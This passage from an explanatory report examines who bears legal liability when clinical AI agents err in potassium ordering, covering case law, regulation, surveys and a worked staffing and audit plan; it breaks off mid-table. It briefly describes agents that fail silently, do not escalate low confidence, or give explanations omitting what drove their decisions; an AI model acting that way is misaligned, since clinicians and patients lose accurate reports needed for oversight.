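That last advantage worries Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence*. They fear that clinicians will absorb liability for decisions they barely control, much as a heat sink draws heat away from a machine. They write about English law, but much of their reasoning applies elsewhere.

A patient who sues the developer has to find the defect in an opaque program and prove that it caused the harm, which is slow and expensive. A patient who sues the doctor needs less evidence. The doctor's employer will normally pay, but only if the doctor herself is found at fault. Tom Lawton, who heads clinical AI at a hospital trust in Bradford, declared among his competing interests that he is "a potential liability sink", meaning that he could be held liable when an AI tool contributes to harm. He and his colleagues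 compare the doctor to the driver of a self-driving car. In many Tesla collisions, Autopilot gave up control less than a second before the impact, and in a country with fault-based rules the driver would probably still be liable.

Defenders of the current rule can reply that negligence law requires only reasonable care, so a physician who could not have spotted the error should win. They can add that she rarely pays out of her own pocket. But Smith, Birchley and Ives argue in *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision-making* that a clinician cannot confidently catch errors in a system the hospital bought because it outperforms her, and that a lawsuit harms her professionally and personally whoever pays. A developer that never pays also has no financial reason to make the product safer than its customers demand.

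The first of these answers is strongest when a tool reaches a strange conclusion through reasoning that nobody can follow. In the case of the incorrect order, the tool missed a blood test that the physician could have looked up in a minute. Holding her partly liable for the error is not obviously unjust, unless the hospital gave her 400 orders to sign and ten seconds for each.

Lawton and colleagues would prefer the software to predict what would happen under each treatment and leave the choice to the clinician and patient. They think clinicians would more readily accept liability for decisions they made themselves. For the potassium order, the software might show the likely potassium level at 23:00 after a small dose and after the usual one. But a prediction made without the kidney tests would also be wrong.

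### How mock jurors judge clinicians who use AI

Most malpractice claims settle out of court, so researchers test jurors' attitudes with invented cases. Medical Xpress (2021) describes an online study in which 2,000 US adults each read one of four scenarios. An AI system recommended either a standard or an unusual drug dose, and the physician either followed or rejected it. According to Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability*, participants mainly considered whether the treatment was standard and whether the physician had followed the AI. Physicians were therefore safest following the AI when its advice was standard. When the advice was unusual, one consideration favored following it and the other favored rejecting it.

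The two factors conflict again with the mistaken order. The physician followed the AI, which would count in her favour, but the usual dose is not standard care for a patient with weak kidneys.

Later studies looked at radiologists who overruled the software. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that mock jurors blamed a radiologist more for missing an abnormality if AI had detected it. They blamed the radiologist less if they also learned how often the AI was wrong. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a study published in March 2026 in which 282 people read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that AI had flagged. Nearly 75% found that he had failed in his duty of care when he read the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it, compared with 53% when he had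 also read it before seeing the AI's result.

This gives some legal support for having physicians enter their own dose before they see the AI's. But it also shows why they may hesitate to change a draft. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, told Penn State, "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." If the day physician halved a correct dose and the patient died of low potassium, his family's lawyer would tell the jury what dose the software had proposed.

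The size of the effects may not carry over to a real courtroom, because the participants read a short summary instead of sitting through a trial with expert witnesses. The later studies also concerned scans rather than orders. No study here tested a case in which the clinician, like the day nurse, never received the AI's message.

### The hospital that chose the tool

A US hospital can be liable for its employees' negligence and for its own. Pennsylvania's highest court, in *Thompson v. Nason Hospital* (1991), listed four duties that a hospital owes directly to patients: to keep its buildings and equipment safe, to select competent physicians, to oversee everyone who treats patients, and to adopt and enforce adequate rules. An AI agent is something between equipment and staff, but whether it is treated as one or the other, the hospital has to choose it carefully and supervise it. Other states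 divide these duties differently.

The distinction matters because many physicians in US hospitals are not employees, and because sometimes no individual was careless. If the family can show only that the hospital had no rule for unacknowledged orders, they need the second kind of claim.

The Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a clinician-led group that includes companies, have issued guidance that could help them. Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen, in *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, published in JAMA in January 2026, summarize its main recommendations:

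- A committee with members from different departments should govern the hospital's AI and report on it to the governing board.
- The hospital should test each tool on its own patients and workflows before using it.
- It should keep monitoring the tool afterwards, more often for tools closer to patient care.
- Staff should be able to report AI safety problems confidentially, and the hospital should share them, without identifying details, with independent organizations.

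At the time of the article, hospitals did not have to follow the guidance to keep their accreditation. But courts can look to respected guidance when deciding what counts as reasonable care. Palmieri and colleagues expect that physicians may cite it to argue that checking the tool was the hospital's job. That argument would help physicians avoid becoming a liability sink.

The argument for hospital liability is that the hospital made the most important decisions, which were to let the agent carry messages about signed orders and to let nurses stop watching for results. Neither the day nurse nor the physician could see how those decisions interacted. The hospital can also change the workflow for every patient at once, and it can insure itself more easily than a nurse can. Lawton and colleagues think negligence law focuses too much on individuals, and they suggest that judging the whole system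 might be better for both patients and staff.

The main objection is that many hospitals cannot do what the guidance recommends. Nearly two thirds of US hospitals have fewer than 100 beds. Palmieri and colleagues cite research finding that 61% of hospitals using AI had tested it locally for accuracy and 44% had tested it locally for bias. A small rural hospital is more likely to buy a finished product and trust the vendor's assurances. Making such a hospital liable could take money from patient care or lead it to avoid a tool that would have helped.

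Palmieri and colleagues note that courts may take limited resources into account. They also ask why thousands of hospitals should each repeat the same tests when a national body could do much of the work once. This argument is convincing for testing an AI model but less so for the missing order. Whether a message reaches the right nurse depends on how each hospital has set up its wards, and no national laboratory can check that. A small hospital can also afford to compare signed orders with delivered ones.

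### What European law will require of hospitals

Article 26 of the EU AI Act sets out the duties of deployers of high-risk AI, a category that includes many AI medical devices. A hospital using such a system must assign qualified staff with the authority to oversee it, follow its instructions for use, monitor it, suspend it if it appears to present a serious risk, and report serious incidents. The hospital must also keep any automatic logs it controls for at least six months. If it controls the input data, it must ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose.

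Hospitals have time to prepare for the high-risk duties. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law moved them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses that the Act lists by name, such as software that sorts emergency patients by urgency. The later date applies to AI in products that already need safety approval, which probably include tools that propose doses.

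The Act relies on supervision and fines and does not itself set compensation for an injured patient. A family suing in a national court could still cite a breach of Article 26 as evidence of carelessness. In the case of the missing order, the family would ask who oversaw the agent that night, and the hospital would need to name that person.

### The developer, and a monitoring order that started 17 hours late

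The court case closest to the missing order involves ordinary software. In April 2016 a surgeon at Virginia Hospital Center removed the gallbladder of Michael Taylor, who was 25 and had sleep apnea. She wanted his blood oxygen monitored continuously, with an alarm if it fell. At 4:34 p.m. she entered the order in the hospital's Cerner system and chose "once" from a menu.

She did not know that this choice moved the start to 10:00 the next morning, a default the hospital had set to suit its pharmacy. The screen where she entered the order still showed 4:34 p.m. The new time appeared on the next screen, but it was in the last of 30 orders, and the software let her sign them without scrolling to the end. Nobody monitored Taylor's oxygen overnight. Staff also missed a routine check due at about 9:00, and at about 10:30 the surgeon found him unresponsive. He can no longer walk or bathe by himself.

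His family settled with the hospital and the surgeon's employer, then sued Cerner for $50 million. A judge ruled for Cerner without a trial. Yeary (2020), writing for a law blog about defending drug and device makers, stressed that the hospital itself had configured the software and had used it for six years before the injury.

The Fourth Circuit's *Ruby Lowe v. Cerner Corporation* (2022) reversed that ruling by two votes to one. The majority held that a jury could find Cerner negligent, for reasons that would matter in a case about an AI agent:

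- **Who controlled the fault.** The hospital chose the 10:00 default, but Cerner had built in the misleading display, and the hospital could not change it.
- **What counted as careful design.** The family's experts relied on published standards for making record software usable. One of them was Ross Koppel, who had led the 2005 study of ordering errors. Government certification of the software did not settle the matter.
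- **Whether Cerner had notice.** In 2009 a physician elsewhere had complained that the software had delayed a patient's drug until the next day. Cerner's response at that hospital was to show the start time in a brighter colour.
- **Other people's mistakes.** Virginia law allows an injury to have several causes, so the family did not have to rule out the surgeon and the nurses. Cerner would escape liability on this ground only by proving that somebody else's negligence was the sole cause.

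Judge Wilkinson, who dissented, called it a "many hands" case in which the hospital was closest to the patient. Staff had missed a handwritten note from the anesthetist asking for the same monitoring, and nobody had questioned an order that conflicted with two others. He argued that one accident in six years of use did not show a defect, and that the family had sued Cerner because it could pay more than Virginia's limits on malpractice awards allowed. He also feared that such lawsuits would keep useful products off the market and make patients less safe. Boranian (2022), on the same blog, pointed out that the order confirmation had shown the correct time.

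The dissent is right that the hospital had several chances to catch the error, but that does not justify software that shows a surgeon the wrong time. A warning on the first screen would have been easy to add. The majority's view of causation also suits AI agents better, because when an agent fails, there will nearly always be someone who might have noticed. The ruling has limited force, however, because the court sent the case back for trial without deciding that Cerner was liable, and did not publish the ruling as binding precedent.

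### Whether software is a product

US product liability law developed for physical goods. *LS&HC Horizons 2023* (2023), by the law firm Hogan Lovells, reports that most US decisions and the leading legal summaries suggest that computerized information is not a "product", though the firm sees the Lowe ruling as a sign that the question is still open. If a court treats an agent as a service, the family may have to prove that the developer was careless, and cannot rely on the stricter rules for defective products. In Lowe, the family had to prove this anyway, because Virginia handles product claims under negligence law.

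Contracts can then move the cost back to the hospital, unless it negotiates different terms before signing. Suppose a jury awards a patient $2 million and assigns 50% of the fault to the hospital, 40% to the developer and 10% to the physician. The patient collects the full award from the hospital, as some states allow. The hospital recovers $200,000 from the physician's insurer and tries to recover $800,000 from the developer. But if the contract caps what the developer owes the hospital at $200,000, the hospital ends up paying $1.6 million, or 80% of the award, even though it was only 50% at fault.

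Holding AI developers liable may be getting harder. Brian Sheppard, a law professor at Seton Hall, told AJMC (2026) that he expects AI companies to be in a stronger position to "immunize themselves from liability". Lawton and colleagues warn that in England, too, a developer's contract may prevent clinicians from recovering a share of what they pay.

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, treats software, including AI systems, as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for injuries from a defect without proof of carelessness. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. If technical complexity still makes the case excessively hard to prove, the patient only has to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The manufacturer also remains responsible for defects caused by updates under its control, and no contract can take away the patient's claim.

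The directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, so older software may remain under the previous rules. Member states have until the same date to put the directive into national law, and a hospital has to check its own country's version. The United Kingdom has left the EU and does not have to adopt the directive. Its Consumer Protection Act 1987 does not appear to cover software supplied without hardware, according to Lawton and colleagues.

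### The FDA's line between advice and a device

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. Under a 2016 law, software that gives recommendations to a clinician may not count as a device if, among other conditions, the clinician can review the basis for each recommendation and does not have to rely mainly on the software. The FDA issued new guidance on this exclusion in January 2026. *The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports that autonomous agents are regulated as devices, and that the FDA has not yet cleared any autonomous prescribing service.

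A tool that drafts a potassium dose and shows the kidney tests beside it might therefore be exempt from FDA review, but one that issues the order itself should not be. The 2016 law also excludes software for hospital administration and many record-keeping functions. These exclusions could cover the part of the agent that carries messages to nurses, although a lost message can do as much harm as a wrong dose. The Minnesota Medical Association's *MMA AI Task Force Summary Report and Recommendations* (2026) criticizes the lack of a national policy to guide the development and use of AI that does not count as a device.

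The Supreme Court held in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) that federal law blocks many state-law claims against medical devices that have passed the FDA's strictest review. Most AI tools do not go through that review, so their developers will seldom have this defense.

### The AI tool as a licensed practitioner

No US hospital can name an AI tool as the practitioner responsible for an order. H.R. 238, a bill introduced in Congress in January 2025, would let AI qualify as a practitioner eligible to prescribe drugs. The bill requires approval by both a state and the FDA, although LaRocco and colleagues describe either one as sufficient. It has no provision on who would pay for a mistake.

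Supporters of licensing think device approval is the wrong model. An opinion article in STAT News, excerpted by Penn LDI (2026), the University of Pennsylvania's health economics institute, argues that the FDA built its process for static products such as imaging software, whereas clinical AI keeps changing. At least 47 states were considering more than 250 bills on clinical AI, which the article calls a patchwork. It also cites projections that the country will be short tens of thousands of doctors over the next decade. The article argues that training more doctors will take years and that AI could help sooner under suitable rules.

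A licence on the medical model would involve an examination, a defined scope of practice, a period under supervision and a board that could suspend the tool. Palmieri and colleagues point out that hospitals can rely on state licensing instead of testing every physician's competence from scratch, but that no equivalent agency exists for AI. Unlike suspending one physician, suspending a tool would stop it in every hospital on the same day, and patients who had come to depend on it would need other care at short notice.

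Some physicians expect AI to work autonomously soon. Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) describes an article in which Zeke Emanuel, a former White House health adviser, and his coauthors say AI will probably be ready to do some medical thinking by itself, and do it better than physicians, by 2030. They argue that keeping humans in the loop may make outcomes worse, and call for new approaches to liability.

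In August 2026 the AMA and the Digital Medicine Society published a framework with a different emphasis. According to Advisory Board (2026), it states that "the objective is not to preserve every task physicians perform today." But the AMA lists five responsibilities that physicians should keep, including applying clinical judgment and accountability. Under this framework, a tool could take over ordering potassium, but a physician would still have to answer for the patient's care.

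The most serious objection to licensing AI tools is that the penalties would not work, because software has no assets to compensate a patient with and no career to lose. Supporters can reply that a state could require the company behind the tool to carry insurance and answer to the board. That would work, but it would make the company liable, and the licence would mainly limit what the tool may do.

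Courts would also need a standard for judging the tool's work. Lawton and colleagues ask whether the tool would have to match a reasonable clinician or only a reasonable AI system. A developer would probably prefer the lower standard, but arguing for it means admitting that the tool is worse than a clinician, and few hospitals would buy the tool after that admission.

### How prescribers divide the responsibility

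LaRocco and colleagues surveyed 136 US clinicians who can prescribe drugs. Of these, 75% were physicians and 22% were nurse practitioners, and most worked in a single university hospital system. Few supported AI that prescribes without a clinician's approval. Support was 23.5% for refills of low-risk drugs in patients without complex conditions, and 5% or lower for new prescriptions.

The survey then described a patient who had a serious reaction to a drug that an AI agent had prescribed. Respondents rated the responsibility of five parties from 0 to 5: the AI company, the regulator, the hospital or health system, the overseeing clinician and the patient. They did this for four scenarios:

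| Scenario | What the agent did | What respondents thought |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It had low confidence, told nobody and did not escalate | Organizations more responsible than individuals |
| 2 | It had high confidence, told nobody and did not escalate | The same, with 0.29 points more for the AI company than in scenario 1 |
| 3 | It reported low confidence and escalated, and the clinician agreed and recorded why | The same, but with weaker evidence of a difference (p = 0.017) |
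| 4 | It reported high confidence and escalated, and the clinician agreed and recorded why | The same, with 0.16 points less for the clinician than in scenario 3 |

LaRocco and colleagues conclude that prescribers want institutions to bear most of the responsibility, and will accept more of it themselves when the AI agent shows its uncertainty and lets them decide. The direction of these findings is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than this summary suggests.

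The comparison groups the clinician and the patient as "individuals" and averages their scores. Respondents gave patients the lowest score in every scenario, which pulls that average down. If they gave a clinician 4, a patient 0 and each organization 3, the average would be 3 for organizations and 2 for individuals, even though the clinician had the highest score. Something like this may have happened, because a figure caption in the paper excludes the escalated cases from the claim that organizations bear more responsibility.

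The escalated scenarios also differ from the others in several ways at once: the agent reports its confidence, a clinician reviews the case, and she agrees with the prescription. People might hold her more responsible because she made a decision, whether or not she knew how confident the agent was. The comparison that isolates confidence, between scenarios 3 and 4, shows a difference of 0.16 points on a scale of 0 to 5.

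Respondents had a personal stake in the answers too. One wrote that if clinicians were responsible at all, "then I would never want to use AI." A survey of patients or hospital lawyers could easily produce a different ranking. But this one does show that prescribers firmly reject responsibility for decisions they never saw, and that they want a say in the controls. About two thirds (67.4%) would let an AI agent prescribe only if it stopped and called a clinician when its confidence fell below a threshold, and only 5.3% thought the AI company should set that threshold.

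### Two orders and four answers

For the two potassium cases, the candidates come out like this:

| Candidate | Wrong order: the patient got too much | Missing order: the patient got nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician | Strong claim against the physician, and possible claims against the pharmacist and the nurse | Weak claim against the physician, who signed the right dose. Possible claim against the day nurse, since the result was in the record |
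| Hospital | Answers for its employees. Directly liable if it never tested how the agent handles missing kidney tests, or left no time for review | Directly liable if it had no alarm for orders that nobody acknowledged |
| Developer | Liable if treating a missing test as a normal one is a design defect, though it will say the physician should have checked | Liable if the agent failed silently. It will say the hospital configured the messages |
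| Licensed AI tool | The tool would answer for the dose, and its company would pay | Unclear, because the prescription was correct |

In the case of the wrong order, several people looked at the dose, and a court can ask whether each of them was careful. Existing law handles this reasonably well, although it may assign too much of the liability to the physician. An AI licence would also make it fairly clear who is accountable, because choosing a dose is a prescriber's job.

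The missing order is harder to resolve under any rule that starts with an individual's mistake. The physician did her job. The day nurse had stopped watching for potassium results because the hospital had given that task to the agent, so a jury might find his reliance on it reasonable. If no employee was negligent, the family has to prove that the hospital itself was negligent or that the product was defective. Licensing would not solve this problem unless the licence also covered what happens after the tool prescribes.

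For the missing order, it seems best to start with the hospital's liability, because the hospital decided how orders were sent and could have set an alarm. The developer should share the cost if its software reported a failed message as delivered, or if the hospital could not have discovered the fault. The case for also holding the physician liable is stronger for the wrong order, if she had the time and information to check it.

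### Shared liability and no-fault compensation

Several proposals would spread the cost. Lawton and colleagues describe one by Helen Smith and Kit Fotheringham, in which clinicians and software companies would pay into a shared insurance pool, with premiums based on measured risk. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging*, a 2025 review, also favours distributing liability more widely and making it strict, so that patients would not have to prove carelessness.

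LaRocco and colleagues suggest dividing liability by the kind of uncertainty. The clinician who chose the treatment should answer for the result when the evidence supports several options, and the developer should when the tool had too little data on similar patients. This is sensible for hard cases, but it does not fit the wrong order. Doctors know how to handle potassium in patients with weak kidneys, and the tool's data may have included thousands of such patients. The tool failed because a test was missing and it went ahead anyway.

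A shared insurance pool would get money to the patient sooner and relieve the physician of some of the pressure. But members would pay for each other's mistakes. If a developer's premium stays the same after its agent has lost 2,000 orders, the developer has little reason to fix the fault. Premiums therefore have to depend on each company's and hospital's own record, so somebody has to count the failures.

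No-fault compensation would go further. New Zealand has compensated people for accidental injuries since 1974 without asking who was to blame, and in return it bars most lawsuits over those injuries. Its scheme can cover treatment injuries, including those caused by failing to treat someone in time, so the patient might qualify in both versions of the potassium case. The United States has a narrower program for vaccine injuries, funded by a tax on each dose of 75 cents per disease it prevents.

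As a rough illustration, the same 75 cents on every order an AI tool handles would raise about $110,000 a year from a ward with 400 such orders a day. That would pay for one $1 million injury every nine years. Nobody has measured how often AI-handled orders cause serious injuries, so it is not known whether this would be enough.

No-fault compensation would probably be better for the patient with brain damage than years in court. His family would not have to prove how an opaque program failed, and payment would not depend on blaming the nurse. But a payment does not explain what happened or repair the fault, so the hospital would still have to investigate, and the licensing boards would still need to deal with careless clinicians.

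All of these schemes also depend on someone discovering the error. In the case of the missing order, the family may hear only that the patient's heart stopped. They will not know they have a claim unless someone checks whether he received the drug the physician signed for at 18:50.

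## Writing down who owns each step: a worked example

Nobody checks whether a patient got his potassium unless that is part of somebody's job. A hospital can assign that job before it starts using an AI agent, and the assignment should fit on one page that is clear enough for a nurse to use on a night shift.

In this example, an agent replaces potassium on a 30-bed ward under a standing order, the third of the four levels of authority. The ward, its staffing and its time limits are invented, so a hospital would need to test the numbers before using them.

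### What the agent may do

Software has helped nurses dose potassium before. *Implementation and evaluation of a nurse-centered computerized potassium regulation protocol* (Hoekstra, Vogelzang and colleagues, 2010) describes GRIP-II, a program that two intensive care units in Groningen, the Netherlands, adopted about twenty years ago. After each blood test, it gave the nurse a rate for the potassium pump and a time for the next test. The share of results that were too low fell from 2.4% to 1.7%, and the share too high fell from 7.4% to 4.8%. The study compared patients before and after the change, and nurses also tested slightly more often afterwards, so the program may not explain all of the improvement.

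GRIP-II ran on fixed rules, not AI, but parts of its design are worth borrowing. It prompted the nurse for facts it could not get from the record, such as how much urine the patient had passed in the last six hours. It also requested a physician when potassium was below 2.8 or above 6.0 mmol/L. An ordinary ward would lack one of its protections, frequent testing. The Groningen units measured potassium about six times a day, so a bad dose would show up within roughly four hours, whereas a ward might not test again until morning.

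The agent in this example has narrow rules:

- It acts on potassium results from 2.8 to 3.4. It orders one dose by mouth from the protocol's table and a repeat blood test four hours later.
- It pages a physician instead if the result is below 2.8, if the patient has weak kidneys, or if it finds no kidney test from the past 24 hours.
- A nurse has to accept each order before giving anything.

It issues about 20 orders a day, half of them doses and half repeat tests.

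"Weak kidneys" has to be defined with a number, and real protocols use different ones. The Division of Acute Care Surgery's *Electrolyte Replacement Guidelines* exclude patients whose kidneys clear less than 30 millilitres of blood a minute. TriHealth's *Adult Electrolyte Replacement Protocol* requires a weight above 40 kg and a level of creatinine (a waste product that builds up when kidneys fail) below 2 mg/dL. An 85-year-old woman who weighs 50 kg and has a creatinine level of 1.5 mg/dL meets both of TriHealth's criteria. By the formula GRIP-II used, her kidneys clear about 22 millilitres a minute, so the Acute Care Surgery guidelines would exclude her. The example uses the limit of 30 millilitres a minute.

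Protocols also differ on when to call a physician. Under the order set in Houston Methodist's *Acute Care Electrolyte Replacement* (2026), staff notify a physician when potassium is below 3, so a result of 2.9 would trigger a call there but not in Groningen. Either limit may be reasonable, but somebody has to choose it and be named as responsible for the choice.

One argument against letting the agent issue these orders at all comes from *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* (2026), a handbook chapter for academic medical centers, which would require a person to explicitly approve every clinical order an agent places. The nurse's acceptance might meet that requirement, and it would arguably make her the person who starts treatment, which is closer to what CMS intended for standing orders. But a physician still signs only afterwards, so a hospital that reads the chapter strictly would stay on the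 second level.

### The assignment

The day shift runs from 07:00 to 19:00 and the night shift from 19:00 to 07:00. "Physician on duty" means the ward physician by day and the night physician, who covers three wards, by night. Each time limit starts when the task appears, unless the table gives another starting point.

| Step | Owner, then deputy | What the owner sees | Time limit | If the limit passes | Who may stop the agent |
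|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice a low result that the agent missed | Charge nurse on shift, then a second nurse she names at the start | A list from the record system of low results with no entry from the agent | 10 minutes | The record system pages the physician on duty | Charge nurse, for the ward |
| Treat a patient whom the protocol excludes | Physician on duty, then the senior physician on call | A page with the result, the reason and the kidney tests | 10 minutes | The page goes to the deputy, and the charge nurse phones if he is silent too | Either physician, for the patient |
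| Check the dose | Day: ward pharmacist. Night: central pharmacist. Then the pharmacist on call | The dose, the dated kidney test and any other potassium the patient is getting | 15 minutes | The charge nurse phones the pharmacy | Pharmacist, for the ward |
| Accept the order and give the dose | The patient's nurse on that shift, then the charge nurse | The order on her own list, with both limits | 10 minutes to accept, 40 to give | The charge nurse owns the order until she finds someone to give the dose | Patient's nurse, for the patient |
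| Draw the repeat blood test | Technician on shift, then the patient's nurse | The collection list, with late tests at the top | 15 minutes after it is due | The patient's nurse draws it | Patient's nurse, for the patient |
| Act on the repeat result | Physician on duty, then the senior physician on call | The old and new results and the dose between them | 35 minutes | The result goes to the deputy | Either physician, for the patient |
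| Sign for each use of the standing order | Physician on duty, then the senior physician on call | A list of unsigned uses | End of the shift | The record system blocks further doses from the agent for that patient | Either physician, for the patient |
| Check the agent as a whole | Lead pharmacist, then the ward's nurse manager, for both shifts | Yesterday's low results set against the doses given | 10:00 each day | The record system pauses the agent at noon | Either of them, for the ward |

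Anyone with the right to stop the agent can do so without asking permission. Only the lead pharmacist, or the nurse manager in her absence, may restart it for the ward. A needless stop causes some delay and extra work, but usually much less harm than a nurse hesitating because she isn't sure she is allowed to stop the agent.

*AI Safety in Health Systems*, a Duke University white paper (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026), recommends pairing a business owner, who knows the clinical work that the tool affects, with a technology owner inside the hospital, even when a vendor supplies the software. In this example, the business owner would be the lead pharmacist, and the technology owner would be a named member of the IT staff, with a deputy for nights. The paper also recommends having a separate team oversee both owners and somebody reassign their duties when people change jobs. Hospitals can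 easily forget to reassign duties, and a table that still lists a pharmacist who left in March is worse than a blank one because it looks finished.

In the example, the charge nurses change over at 07:30 and 19:30, half an hour after the other nurses, because many orders may be issued around shift change. *Examination of Electrolyte Replacements in the ICU Utilizing MIMIC-III Dataset* (Ghannam, Malihi and Laudanski, 2021) found that, in older intensive care records from a Boston hospital, orders to replace potassium and similar salts peaked around 7 a.m., with a smaller peak around 6 p.m. Most of the blood samples were taken at about 6 a.m. The study excluded patients with kidney disease, but the timing probably reflects the hospital's routine more than the patients. On a ward with the same routine, the agent would issue many of its orders just as the nurses were going home. Until the charge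 nurses change over, the outgoing charge nurse owns every order that no nurse has accepted.

### Testing each owner

Naming an owner in a table does not guarantee that she will act. The hospital can check whether each owner knows the duty is hers, can see a failure, and has the time and authority to respond to it.

| Owner | Does she know? | Can she see a failure? | Does she have the time and authority? |
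|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's nurse | Ask her in mid-shift which potassium orders are hers | Hold back one message about a test order, and see whether the order still reaches her list | Ask whether she may refuse a dose by herself, and when a nurse here last did |
| Charge nurse | Ask who owns an order that nobody has accepted | Add an invented low result to the list and time her response | Count the alarms she got on a busy evening and the minutes each one took |
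| Physician on duty | Phone the night physician and ask who treats patients whom the protocol excludes | Send a test page at 19:05 and see whose phone rings | Compare the 10-minute limit with how fast she answered pages last month |
| Pharmacist | Ask the night pharmacist what he checks that the agent doesn't | Show him an order with no kidney test and see whether the screen makes that plain | Have him pause the agent from his own screen |
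| Technician | Ask who draws the blood if he is called away | See whether a late test looks different from one not yet due | Ask whether he can hand a test to the nurse without a supervisor |
| Lead pharmacist | Ask who does the daily check when she is on holiday | Ask how many low results got no dose yesterday | Ask whether she could pause the agent today, and who would object |

The tests have to include nights and weekends. They need invented patients in a test copy of the record, or at least orders that nobody can mistake for real ones. If an owner fails a test, the fault is normally in the design. For example, retraining her won't help if the list she needs is missing from her screen.

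The charge nurse is the weak point on this ward because she appears in four of the eight rows, as owner, deputy or the person who has to phone. If one in five of the day's orders runs late and each late one takes her five minutes, she will spend 20 minutes a day on them. The late orders will bunch at shift change, when she is busiest. The night physician may run out of time, since two other wards can page her in the same ten minutes. If a hospital finds that the night physician misses the limit half the time, it should either make the deputy the owner at night or keep the agent off then.

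### The potassium case with an owner missing

Suppose the hospital adopts every row of the assignment table except the second. The committee that wrote the protocol listed the patients the agent must not treat but never considered who would treat them.

At 18:40 the laboratory reports a potassium of 2.9. At 18:41 the agent finds that morning's kidney test, correctly excludes the patient and records "not eligible". Because the agent has made an entry, the patient's result never appears on the charge nurse's list of missed results. The day nurse gets no new task, and nobody pages the physician. At 19:00 the day nurse tells the night nurse that the afternoon was quiet.

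At 06:00 the morning sample shows 2.6, and the agent excludes him again. A physician notices on her ward round at 08:00, more than thirteen hours after the first result. No message went missing, and the agent followed its rules. A hospital that checked only the agent's orders would find nothing wrong, because the agent issued none for this patient.

### The potassium case with every owner in place

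With the second row restored, the agent pages the day physician at 18:41. She is at a cardiac arrest and doesn't answer. At 18:51 the page goes to the senior physician on call, who looks up the kidney tests and asks the nurse what is in the drip. At 18:55 he signs for a small dose and a repeat blood test at 23:00.

The pharmacist releases the dose at 19:03. No nurse has accepted it yet, so the day charge nurse, who is still on the ward, owns it and asks the night nurse to take it. The night nurse accepts at 19:04, one minute before the limit, and gives the dose at 19:25. The technician draws the blood at 23:10, and the laboratory reports 3.3 at 23:50. The night physician has until 00:25 to decide whether to give more.

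The patient gets his potassium 45 minutes after the first result, even though the first owner was unavailable and the staff changed halfway through. That is still slower than if the day nurse had seen the result and found a physician in the corridor.

### What the record has to hold

If the patient had come to harm anyway, the hospital would need to work out what happened that evening, so the agent needs its own identity in the record system. If it works through the day nurse's login, the record will show that he opened the result at 18:41 and did nothing, which is false and would look very bad to a licensing board.

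*Agentic Safety and Guardrails* asks that an agent leave a log entry wherever a person doing the same thing would leave one, showing which agent opened what, for which patient, when, and what action followed. For an order, the hospital should also record whose authority the agent was using and what people did next. For the complete run, the record might look like this:

| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
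| Who acted? | The potassium agent, under its own account, with its software version |
| On whose behalf? | The ward's potassium protocol, with its version and the committee that approved it |
| What did it read? | Potassium 2.9, reported 18:40. Kidney test, reported 07:10. Drug list, opened 18:41 |
| What did it propose? | No dose, and a page to the physician on duty because of weak kidneys |
| Who approved what? | The senior physician on call signed for a small dose at 18:55. The pharmacist released it at 19:03 |
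| What did staff carry out? | The night nurse accepted at 19:04 and gave the dose at 19:25 |

The times beside each fact matter because an agent may work from an old copy of the record. If a new kidney test had arrived at 18:30 and the agent had read only the one from 07:10, the entry would show that the agent had used the older result. The log should also include the unanswered page at 18:41.

A separate account is also useful before anything goes wrong, because the hospital can limit it to reading results and placing potassium orders.

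### What an auditable agent can show

This kind of log records what the agent read and did, but not which information affected its decision. Asking the AI model for its reasons has limited value, because its explanation can leave out the findings that drove the decision. In *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) built an agent called Decision2Care that produces a more useful record.

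At each step, Decision2Care's software asks an AI model a closed question, such as which action to take next or whether to order a certain test. The model returns a probability for every option rather than prose, and fixed rules turn those probabilities into actions. For example, the agent takes the most probable action, and it orders a test if the probability for that test is at least 0.5. The log records the question, the patient information available at that moment, the probabilities and the rule.

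A reviewer can then delete one result, ask the AI agent the same question again, and see whether the answer changes. Bao and colleagues did this with the records of 546 emergency admissions to a Boston hospital. The agent got 86.5% of the diagnoses right. It was highly confident in 269 cases and wrong in four of them. The researchers traced each error to a single imaging report. When they removed that report from each case, the agent got three of the four diagnoses right. In the fourth, an ultrasound report had called the findings compatible with an inflamed gallbladder, and the agent adopted that diagnosis for a patient whose recorded illness was pancreatitis.

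When the researchers withheld electrolyte, kidney and glucose results, the average probability that the agent would order electrolyte replacement, such as potassium, fell by 0.33, as it should. The agent also checked its drug orders against allergies and kidney function, and logged each problem it found. For one patient with appendicitis and an allergy, it logged rejecting two antibiotic combinations before choosing a third. A hospital could test its potassium agent the same way, by deleting the kidney test from a saved case. If the agent still proposes a dose, the hospital has found the fault behind the wrong order without harming anyone.

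All of this work used old records, and Bao and colleagues say they did not study how clinicians would use the log, what reviewing a case would cost, or whether patients would benefit. They also knew the recorded diagnosis when they looked for errors. A physician on a ward would not have that diagnosis to check against, so she would have to notice that something was wrong before she thought to open the log. The log also covers the agent's decisions but not whether a nurse ever saw the order, so it would be much more useful for explaining the wrong order than the missing one.

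### How many orders to check

Before the lead pharmacist trusts the agent, she will want to check a run of its orders by hand. Suppose she checks 300 and finds no errors. The true error rate may still be above zero, but she can say with roughly 95% confidence that it is below 1%. If 1% of all orders were wrong, the chance of drawing 300 correct ones would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%.

The shortcut for this is called the rule of three. Divide 3 by the number of orders checked, provided that none was wrong.

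| Orders checked, no errors | True error rate is probably below | Days needed at 20 orders a day |
|---|---|---|
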